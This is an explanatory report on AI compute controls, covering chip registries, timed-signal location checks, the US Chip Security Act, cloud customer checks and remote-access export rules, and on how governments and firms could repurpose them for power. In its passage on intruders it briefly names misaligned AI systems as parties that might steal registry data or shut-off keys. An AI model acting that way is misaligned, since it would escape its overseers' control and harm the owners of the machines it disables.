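# How controls on AI computing power could be used to entrench power, and which designs limit that

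## What compute controls are and how they give power to whoever runs them

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. For the most advanced systems, it comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. A compute control is any rule or device that monitors, allocates or restricts the use of compute. Examples include laws that limit the sale of advanced chips to China and the identity checks that a cloud company runs on its customers. Engineers have also designed chips that would work only with permission, though most of these designs have not been built.

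Governments and researchers usually defend such controls as a way to learn who could build a dangerous AI system and to stop them in time. But a government that can locate every large cluster of chips can also see what its rivals are building, and a firm can use its power to switch off dangerous customers against its competitors. The controller is whoever can operate a compute control: a government, a firm, an international body, or someone who has broken in. Repurposing means using a control for a purpose other than the one that justified it.

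### Why AI chips are easy to control

An AI model needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost and send across a border in seconds, whereas chips have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and powered. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute governable. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip and a government can block its shipment. It is quantifiable, because each chip performs a known number of operations per second. Finally, very few firms can make the chips. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary by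 four of the nineteen (Heim, Anderljung and colleagues), tells readers that it is healthy to be suspicious for that reason.

An outside group with no power to demand records can already count new AI chips to within a fifth or so. The research group Epoch AI estimates sales by model and by quarter, using company accounts and analysts' reports. It puts sales of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips in the third quarter of 2024 at about 791,000, with a 90% range of roughly 676,000 to 930,000. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) leaves smuggled chips out of its totals, and cites an uncertain estimate that over 100,000 Nvidia chips reached China in 2024 despite US controls. That is small compared with the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. But Heim and colleagues estimated that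 training an advanced system took tens of thousands of chips, so a nearly complete count could still miss a serious project.

At some stages of chip production, a controller has to deal with only one or two firms. The Dutch company ASML is the sole supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and China can currently neither make nor obtain them, according to a report that Euronext (2026) carried in July. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. A few Korean and American firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chips designed by Nvidia provide over 60% of all AI compute, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide much of the rest.

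Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google owned about a quarter of the world's total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all of their compute from larger companies.

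No firm or country in this chain is self-sufficient, though. American designers depend on Asian factories, the factories on foreign equipment, and the equipment makers on specialised parts from several countries. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes the result as asymmetric interdependence. A firm or country that controls one stage is often a customer at another, and its targets may be able to retaliate.

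### The kinds of control

A chip registry is a record of who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is. Sastry and colleagues outlined an international version, in which makers and resellers would report every transfer. A location check would test such a record by estimating where a chip is, for example by timing its response to a signal.

Most AI developers rent their chips, so a registry would often list only the cloud provider that owns them. A cloud customer check (also called know-your-customer, or KYC) requires cloud providers to identify who rents their compute. A US executive order of October 2023 called for such checks on foreign customers, but a second order revoked it in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

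An export licence is government permission to send controlled goods or technology to a foreign country or person. The United States has used export licensing to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

A training licence would be legal permission to train an AI model above a set size or capability. Regulators measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. The European Union's AI Act does not require a licence, but it imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, such as assessing risks and reporting serious incidents.

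A hardware-enabled mechanism is built into the chip or its housing, so it does not rely on law or contract alone. One design is the operating licence, a digitally signed permission that expires. Without a valid licence, the chip runs slowly or not at all. In another design, several parties must sign before a large computation can start. Such designs are still far from use. Ansari graded 20 hardware-level mechanisms by feasibility and found that cloud companies' billing records can already support monitoring, while a tamper-resistant meter on the chip still needs research. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread.

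Any of these can become a kill switch, a way for an outside party to stop a chip, service or model that someone else relies on. A legal order can do the same without special hardware, as the US order against Anthropic's models did in June 2026.

### What the controls are for

Sastry and colleagues sort the uses of compute controls into three functions: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. If a law requires safety measures in large training runs, a regulator can punish only the breaches it knows about. Similarly, a state that accepts treaty limits on its own AI development wants to know that other signatories are keeping to theirs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments can rule out covert, dangerous development if they can both account for nearly all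 AI chips and verify that those chips are being used for something else.

Allocation is the ability to influence who gets compute. A government can use it to help universities or poorer countries, or to keep chips away from people likely to misuse them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that states should treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium, so that rogue actors cannot gather enough of them. As evidence, it cites a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to develop a model and the model's scores on standard benchmarks.

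Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to a breach of the rules, for instance by halting a training run. Law mostly lets people act and holds them liable for harm afterwards, and Sastry and colleagues think this will often suit AI as well. They make an exception for harm too large for anyone to compensate. Stopping a dangerous training run in advance would fall under that exception.

This safety case is much stronger for large systems than for small ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, took about a hundredth of the compute of GPT-4. Researchers with one chip and $200 removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat. A control aimed at the largest training runs would have missed both. Such a control reaches only tens of organisations, and they are the ones that a controller has most to gain from watching or blocking. The uranium comparison also understates how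 much power a controller would hold, because enriched uranium has few uses, as Sastry and colleagues note, while a capable AI model has a very wide range of them.

### How the same functions become power

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a state can turn a commercial network into a weapon. Networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by joining where everyone else already is. One of the paper's cases is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange international payments. European and American banks founded it in the 1970s, partly because they feared depending on a system owned by a single New York bank. By 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries, and there was almost no way to move money internationally without it.

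A state with authority over such a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which one observer can watch everybody. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. To do either, the state needs legal or physical authority over the hub, not just a hub on its territory, and domestic institutions that allow it to use that authority. For example, the United States could make internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they cut other countries off.

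Chip makers and cloud companies are the hubs of the compute market. Visibility gives whoever controls them the panopticon effect, the ability to gather information about everyone who depends on the hubs. A regulator that collects reports on every large training run would know more about the field than any developer, and Sastry and colleagues warn that even one employee moving from the regulator to a competing firm could have substantial consequences. Allocation and enforcement give the controller the chokepoint effect, the ability to cut others off from compute.

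The comparison with SWIFT fits some compute controls better than others. Banks use SWIFT every day, but a buyer doesn't need the chipmaker to keep using a chip. A government that refuses an export licence can therefore keep its target from getting more chips, but not from using the ones it already has. Cloud services are more like SWIFT, because customers depend on the provider every hour. Hardware-enabled mechanisms would make chip owners dependent in the same way, because the mechanisms stay in the chip wherever it goes and whoever owns it. If a chip needed an operating licence that expired each month, the issuer could then decide whether the owner could keep using it.

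Exemptions are a third route to power. A wider ban makes a waiver worth more, so the controller can ask for more in return. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, the European Union set out to seek exemptions. That same year, the president of En+, a Russian energy and metals group, stepped down to help the company win a waiver from US sanctions. Farrell and Newman cite newspaper reports of both cases.

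The controller can also exempt itself. Governments have a ready reason to do so, because disclosing information about their data centres, especially military ones, is particularly sensitive. Suppose a state caps the size of training runs for everyone except its own defence ministry. The cap may still make the world safer, but it also gives the ministry a lead that no one else may lawfully close, an advantage it would not get if the cap applied to the state as well.

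### Who abuses a control, and against whom

The first danger is that a state uses a control against other states. The United States and China control about 90% of the compute behind frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), and almost every other country reaches such systems through foreign companies' services, so its access depends on what those companies and their governments decide. Even the strongest state is somewhat exposed. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, a 2025 article for Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman argue that other powers have begun to do to the United States what it did to them. States targeted by a control also look for ways around it. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by working on wireless. Sastry and colleagues expect chip controls to similarly push China to build its own supply chain,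 which would eventually weaken the controls.

A state can also turn a control on its own people, such as political opponents or firms that have fallen out of favour. Sastry and colleagues, who favour compute governance, warn that it could "infringe on civil liberties, prop up the powerful, and entrench authoritarian regimes". The main protection they propose is to keep controls narrow. They estimate that AI data-centre chips were roughly one in 400,000 of the chips made in 2022, so a control that covers only those would not affect phones and home computers. That protects ordinary users from surveillance, but it does little for an AI developer that has fallen out with the government, because the control still covers the chips it uses.

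Firms can use controls against competitors without a statute. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists ways to do this, including allocating scarce capacity, setting licensing terms and choosing which customers to support. Anthropic rents its compute mainly from Google and Amazon, and Google builds models that compete with Anthropic's. Sastry and colleagues saw no sign in 2024 that compute providers were using this power for political or ideological ends, though they thought this could happen later. They also noted that chip makers could use remote enforcement to police their own terms of service. A firm may also persuade a regulator to write rules that only large companies can afford to follow.

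The last kind of abuse comes from intruders. Someone who breaks into a chip registry can learn where the world's AI capacity is, and someone who steals the keys to a remote shut-off can disable other people's machines. Sastry and colleagues count misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their makers did not intend, among the possible intruders. Intruders ignore the courts and statutes that restrain a lawful controller, so the protection has to come from the design, for example from keys that no single party holds or from leaving out the shut-off.

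### Five questions for each control

The same questions apply to every control, whether it is in force, before a legislature or only on paper:

1. Who can operate it, including by theft or by pressure on the firm that runs it?
2. What can they see?
3. What can they stop, and does that include chips and services already in use?
4. Who can refuse to carry out an order, or block it?
5. What remedy does the target have?

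Refusing to take part in a control can prevent harm, while a remedy comes only after the harm is done. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States could cut others off from SWIFT, which is headquartered in Belgium, only with its allies' agreement. Chip production also runs through several countries, but that protects a target only if more than one of them must act for the control to work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that a hardware mechanism belonging to a single vendor or country could recreate the imbalance of power that its designers meant to limit. It recommends open technical standards and rules that lapse unless lawmakers renew them.

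Sastry and colleagues suggest remedies such as judicial review, internal inspectors general, whistleblower protection and public reports on the regulator's actions. Most of these take time, and a developer that loses its compute for six months may fall behind its competitors before a court hears the case. The remedies are also domestic, so a foreign company or government may have no standing to use them.

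## Chip registries and location checks: the US Chip Security Act

Proposals for chip registries agree that each entry should record a chip, its owner and its location, but disagree about who should read it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) choose an international body, which would register chip factories, AI chips and data centres. Their paper, written for the British research agency ARIA, concerns a future kind of AI chip with a second processor that can prove how the owner has used the chip. The registry would also cover AI chips without that processor, so that nobody could stockpile them in a data centre unknown to the body. National intelligence agencies would look for cheating and probably report it to the body, much as they do with nuclear weapons technology. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of compute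 would escape the system, and think it could probably exempt consumer graphics chips.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let the Commerce Department list the location and current end-user of every advanced AI chip exported from the United States. A single government would hold this list. The bill does not define "end-user", so it is unclear whether the list would name only the companies that run data centres or also the customers who rent their chips. A list of operators would show only which data centres hold the chips, while one that included customers would also show who is developing AI abroad.

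### The smuggling behind the bill

US export controls keep the most advanced chips from China only if buyers elsewhere don't pass them on. The Justice Department has charged people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to the news report *US Panel Advances Chip Security Act to Block AI Semiconductor Smuggling*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, reproduces advertisements for Nvidia's H100 chips on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). There is little doubt that smuggling happens, but its scale is much less certain.

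Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of advanced chips that they thought likely to end up in China. This method requires investigators to suspect a shipment beforehand, whereas the bill's sponsors want a routine check on every exported chip.

### What the bill would require

Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the bill in May 2025. The original version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to a bill-tracking page, wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

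Rehman (2026), who supports tighter controls, compares the two versions in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* and finds the later one slower. The later version gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirement, and two years rather than one to study stronger mechanisms. Commerce could then take up to two more years to require those mechanisms, so they might not arrive until about four years after the bill became law.

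Huizenga later offered a version of the bill as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. It allows four kinds of check:

- Auditors could visit the data centre periodically and count the chips.
- A company could periodically attest that it still has all its chips. (Here an attestation is a company's statement, not a signed message from a chip.) The company must have its headquarters in the United States, be a subsidiary of one that does, or have the Secretary of Commerce's approval as reliable.
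- The chip could exchange timed signals with a "trusted landmark server", a computer whose own location is known.
- The Secretary could accept any other mechanism that shows with significant confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The Secretary chooses among these options and may set different requirements for different regions and companies, based on national security, foreign policy objectives and the risk of diversion. The Secretary could therefore accept a yearly statement from a favoured country but require one out of favour to admit inspectors. The attestation option also favours American cloud companies, since their foreign competitors would need the Secretary's approval to use it.

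Several powers changed between the first text and the June amendment:

| | Bill as introduced, May 2025 | Amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification within 180 days | A mechanism of the Secretary's choice within one year |
| Who must supply data for the record | Holders of export licences and other authorisations | Anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips |
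| Study of stronger mechanisms | Includes ways to modify illicitly acquired chips | Does not mention modifying chips |
| Stronger mechanisms, if judged appropriate | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require them |
| Kill switches | No provision | Creates no duty to require them |

If Congress enacted the June wording at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by late July 2027 and propose rules roughly two months later. The final rule and the first requirement would be due by the end of 2027. That requirement would apply only to the extent that it matched Commerce's recommendations in the July report.

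The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). By then lawmakers were moving to add three export-control measures to the package, and Beijing had protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In October the House and Senate were still reconciling their versions, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the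 Chip Security Act will probably become law. But as of 4 December the negotiators had not released their text, which may differ from the June wording.

### How a timed signal locates a chip

A timed check has to establish which chip is responding and how far away it is. ASF and GeoComply's *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, which a vendor of location checks co-wrote, explains how a chip can prove its identity. The chip holds a secret key that its hardware is designed never to release. A server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with the key, and the server checks the signature. Software imitating the chip can't produce a valid signature without the key.

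The server also measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a company has permission to run a chip in Malaysia, and a server in Singapore gets its reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 km of Singapore. That rules out Hainan, the nearest large Chinese territory, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A cautious verifier might instead assume the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which widens the limit to 1,500 km and still rules out Hainan.

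Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so most chips are closer than their reply time suggests. Delay can make a chip seem farther away but never nearer, so a fast reply is much more informative than a slow one. A reply after 30 milliseconds would put the chip within 3,000 km of Singapore, which includes Hong Kong, but the chip could still be in Malaysia behind a slow connection. An official who treated every slow reply as evidence of smuggling would accuse many honest owners. The June amendment would partly allow for this by requiring any rule on reporting failed checks to give owners reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

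Using more servers narrows the area. The 1,000 km circle around Singapore contains both Kuala Lumpur and Jakarta. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply from the chip after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 km of that city, which rules out Jakarta and Singapore, the nearer of the two at about 300 km away. The Foundation for American Innovation describes systems that use a dozen or more servers. Every unexplained millisecond in the round trip still adds 100 km of uncertainty. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

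A successful check proves that a chip with a particular key was inside a certain area when it replied. It doesn't show who was using the chip or for what, and a chip that is switched off doesn't reply. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* gives the example of a server in Singapore, which could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud or to a Chinese shell company training a model. A location check would pass in both cases. The Center opposes the bill, but its example holds regardless. A location check can catch smuggled chips but not Chinese companies that rent chips abroad.

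### Nvidia's own location software

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, came out against the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in technical discussions had been "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

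Nvidia's conduct supports Foster's account, which is a sponsor's recollection of private talks. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool customers use to monitor how their chips perform across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country the chips were in. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that buy AI chips mainly to rent them out. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would begin.

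Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Those chips make up at most a few per cent of the world's AI compute. The system shows only that location checks work when the owner cooperates, so the industry association may still be right that they are untested on owners who want to hide their chips.

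Nvidia can impose this without a statute, because neoclouds need its chips. Before allocating any, it reportedly also demands a list of each neocloud's customers and their capacity needs, and it can reportedly take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, cites the technology news site The Information for this and says Nvidia declined to comment. If the report is right, Nvidia will be able to match the locations of a neocloud's chips with the names of the companies that rent them, while also deciding how many more chips that neocloud gets. It could use this information to favour one neocloud over another or to find customers to serve directly, though there is no public evidence that it has done so. A neocloud that objects can only look for another supplier, and most of the world's AI compute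 comes from Nvidia's chips.

### What a controller could do with the data

An official can learn a good deal about what a rival can build from its chip count. Ten thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed perform about 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a developer using them would need about a month to reach 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. An official who saw 10,000 H100s arrive at one site would therefore know roughly when they could be used to finish a model of that size. If the record also named the tenant, the official would know whose model it was likely to be.

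Commerce could use such data to choose targets for sanctions. It already learns the intended user from each licence application, and the record would add where the chips went afterwards and who has them now. That would show which foreign companies would suffer most from losing further supplies of American chips. Whether this would count as repurposing is debatable, because the bill's backers have never described smuggling as their only concern. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*, one of them speaks of defending America's "advantage over China" and protecting American industry, which is broad enough to cover almost any use of the data against a foreign competitor.

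To seize chips, a government needs their address and someone with legal authority there. An auditor's report provides the address, while a timed signal accurate to within 20 miles is too imprecise. The US government would still have to persuade the host country to seize the chips, and that country could refuse.

The data could also help someone plan an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that likened AI chips to enriched uranium, argues that states can deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, if necessary by attacking data centres. The largest sites are hard to hide, so a registry would reveal more about smaller or discreet sites, and about which buildings hold most of a country's AI capacity. The US registry would be a poor guide to targets in China, because it would omit Chinese-made chips and list smuggled ones only at the addresses they had left. It would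 be much more useful for finding targets in allied and neutral countries, so the worst case may be that an intruder steals it from the US government.

The June amendment does little to limit secondary use of the record. It doesn't restrict what Commerce may do with the record, set a date for deleting entries, or put an expiry date on the power to keep them. It incorporates two sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Section 1761(h) shields licensing information from public-records requests unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. It also has enforcement agencies share information with each other, so it protects companies from competitors more than from the government. Section 1762 exempts decisions under the export-control law from the ordinary procedure for challenging federal agencies in court, so a foreign company that Commerce wrongly accused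 of diversion would have trouble getting a judge to review the decision.

The June amendment is narrower than the original in one respect. The 2025 bill told Commerce to consider mechanisms that would serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate. The amendment replaces this with a list of aims. Most concern smuggling and how the mechanism itself works, but one, ensuring US technology leadership, is very broad. The Secretary could still add any country to the list of "destinations of concern". Commerce could also waive any of the requirements, though the conditions make it harder to trade a waiver for a favour. It would have to find that the mechanisms harmed US competitiveness and national security and that its other powers had failed to deal with rival foreign chips. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice with a quantitative analysis.

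The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States. This protects American developers and keeps the domestic chips of the government's opponents out of the record. It also means that the US government would monitor its allies' compute without disclosing its own.

### Whether the bill allows a kill switch

Supporters say the bill rules out remote disabling. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, responds to Nvidia's slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its publication *The Chip Security Act*, saying that the bill "explicitly forbids these mechanisms".

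Under the June amendment, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside a set area. This wording would not forbid the Secretary from requiring one. Another clause preserves all of the Secretary's other enforcement powers under export-control law, and a future Secretary might argue that those powers allow such a requirement as a condition of an export licence. The amendment also doesn't stop a chip designer from adding a kill switch voluntarily.

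The checks named in the amendment (audits, company statements and timed signals) only report where chips are and would not themselves stop a chip from running. The danger is that they make it easier to add a shut-off later. A chip that regularly proves its identity to a server has much of what an operating licence needs, and lacks only an instruction to stop when the server withholds approval. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before they could connect.

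### Checking for smuggling without building a map

Enforcing the export controls takes less information than the bill would let Commerce collect. Commerce mainly needs to know whether a chip is in a forbidden country, and the 10-millisecond reply in Singapore is enough to establish that without revealing the city. The operator of the landmark servers could report only that a chip had passed and then discard the timings. This check would miss a chip that moved from an approved company to a shell company in the same country, so occasional audits would still be necessary. Rehman argues that these audits should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, but the bill requires only that they be periodic.

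Owners could keep the detailed records themselves. A cloud company would log the location and user of each chip and send the regulator a cryptographic fingerprint of the log, a short string that would no longer match if anyone altered an entry. The regulator would ask for particular entries only when a check failed or it had other evidence of diversion. The fingerprint can't show that the entries were true when the company wrote them, so the regulator would still need to test some against the chips themselves. The June amendment already does part of this, because any reporting duty would begin only when a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be. The central record has no such limit, since Commerce could include chips that had passed every check.

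Congress could also write limits into the statute by allowing Commerce to use the record only to investigate illegal diversion, requiring a court order before another agency could see it, and setting a date for its deletion. These limits would restrain only officials who obey the law and would not prevent theft of the data, which is a reason to collect less of it. Someone would also need to check compliance. An auditor outside Commerce could examine a log of every search and report to Congress on who had looked up which company.

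A foreign government has less reason to trust an auditor who answers to Congress. This matters because Rehman wants to make the record compulsory so that it can be used to verify a future treaty on AI. Other parties to the treaty could not tell whether the US government had left entries out, and the record would not cover chips inside the United States. The international registry in Aarne and Petrie would suit a treaty better, as long as it also covered American data centres.

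## Customer checks and service cut-offs at cloud providers

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but not who is renting it. The cloud company that owns the chip usually knows more about who is renting it, because it has to bill a customer. A cloud customer check can have up to three stages. When a customer opens an account, the provider identifies them and, if they are a company, its owners. While the customer uses the service, the provider tracks how much compute they use and reports very large training runs to the government. The provider refuses or ends service if the customer fails the check or the government forbids the account.

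### The safety case

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed that providers run these checks on their largest AI customers. They noted that a Chinese company barred by US export controls from buying an advanced chip could still rent one. Renting gives a government finer control than selling, because a provider can suspend one customer's access and restore it later.

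In Ansari's scheme, the provider would add up the chip-hours each customer had used and set warnings at fixed fractions of a regulatory threshold. It would not need to read the customer's data or code. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes roughly a month on 10,000 H100s, or about 7 million chip-hours. If the threshold were set at that level, a provider with a warning at half the threshold would start asking questions at 3.5 million.

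Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce the rules. They argued that providers can mostly tell the type and size of a customer's workload from data they already hold. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and network traffic, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. A developer could also split a training run between several providers or use its own chips, which cloud companies cannot monitor. Customer checks would still cover OpenAI and Anthropic, because they rent almost all of their compute.

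### The rule Commerce proposed in 2024

The most detailed US plan for such a check is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a rule proposed by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls. It would have covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks, including resellers. Commerce estimated that there were between 25 and 1,837 of them. The rule would not have covered foreign subsidiaries, but American providers would have had to make their foreign resellers run the same checks and stop working with any that failed to fix problems.

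The identity check would have applied to accounts of any size. Even a foreigner who took a free trial of one small server would have had to give a name, address, email address, phone number and means of payment. The provider would also have had to record the IP address and time of each visit to the account. If the customer was a company, the provider would have had to identify every individual who owned at least 25% of it or had substantial control over it. It would have had to keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account. American customers would have been exempt once the provider had established that they were American.

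A second duty applied to AI. A provider would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have included:

- the customer's identity, owners and payment details
- the estimated number of operations in the training run
- the expected start and completion dates
- the type of AI chip and other information on training practices
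- how the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be protected, and any serious security incidents in the past four years.

The proposal did not say how large a model had to be to require a report. Commerce would have set the technical conditions later through interpretive rules, which US agencies can normally issue without asking for public comment. The department could therefore have extended the reporting requirement to smaller models with little outside scrutiny.

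Commerce could also have ordered providers to close or restrict accounts, either for a particular foreign person or for customers across a whole country. The order had to be based on malicious cyber activity, so training a large model would not have been enough. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to consult six other senior officials, publish written reasons and notify Congress within ten days. An order would have lapsed after a year unless the Secretary renewed it, and providers would not have had to act for 180 days. These are real limits, but the proposal gave the customer no hearing or appeal, and a country-wide order would have affected customers who were not suspected of anything.

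Exemptions gave Commerce a less visible form of influence. It could excuse a provider from the identity checks if the provider had a good programme against abuse, and voluntary cooperation with law enforcement was one factor in that decision. Because Commerce could revoke the exemption at any time, a provider that wanted to keep it would have had a reason to hand over information that no court had ordered it to disclose.

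The rule has not taken effect. The training reports relied on the executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The identity checks and account orders rely on an order from January 2021, and the White House extended the underlying national emergency in March 2026. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as proposed but not enacted. Commerce has apparently neither finalised nor withdrawn it since.

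### Remote access as an export

Congress has tried to close the rental gap through export law instead. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026) explains that Commerce has not required licences for cloud computing because it has not treated it as an export. The Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce require licences for remote access to controlled chips and punish violations. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22.

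Commerce could use the new power where an item's use "could pose a serious risk" to US national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Foreign policy is a broad ground, and a future administration might argue that it covers a company from a country in a trade dispute with the United States.

The bill is not law. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins, and the Senate has apparently not passed it. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) described the legislation as still moving through Congress on 30 July. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced a Senate version in December 2025, which IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises for defining cloud services too narrowly.

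Commerce has meanwhile restricted remote access by controlling the chips rather than their rental. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has been in force since 19 November. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre in any country needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre also needs a licence if it later takes on such customers. Operators must therefore check who ultimately owns their customers.

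This rule has a size threshold, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the US government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their peak speed, those chips would take just over a year to perform 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore exempts small customers but still covers clusters much smaller than those leading developers use.

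Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That gives the US government influence over foreign operators who depend on future shipments of American chips. It is unclear who directs the policy day to day. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it.

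### A list of who is training what

The 2024 proposal would have given Commerce advance notice of many foreign AI models, including their completion dates, and let it demand further information about anything that raised national security concerns. An official could have used the advance notice to look for dangerous projects, but also to time an export restriction or warn an American competitor. The proposal restricted whom providers could share customer records with, but not how Commerce could use the training reports.

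France's AI Commission said the October 2023 order would help in "reinforcing American dominance by slowing the development of foreign AI capabilities", according to Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*. A separate provision of the order did require American developers to report their own largest training runs. If Congress extended cloud checks to Americans, a government could also learn what a domestic company it disliked was planning without asking the company.

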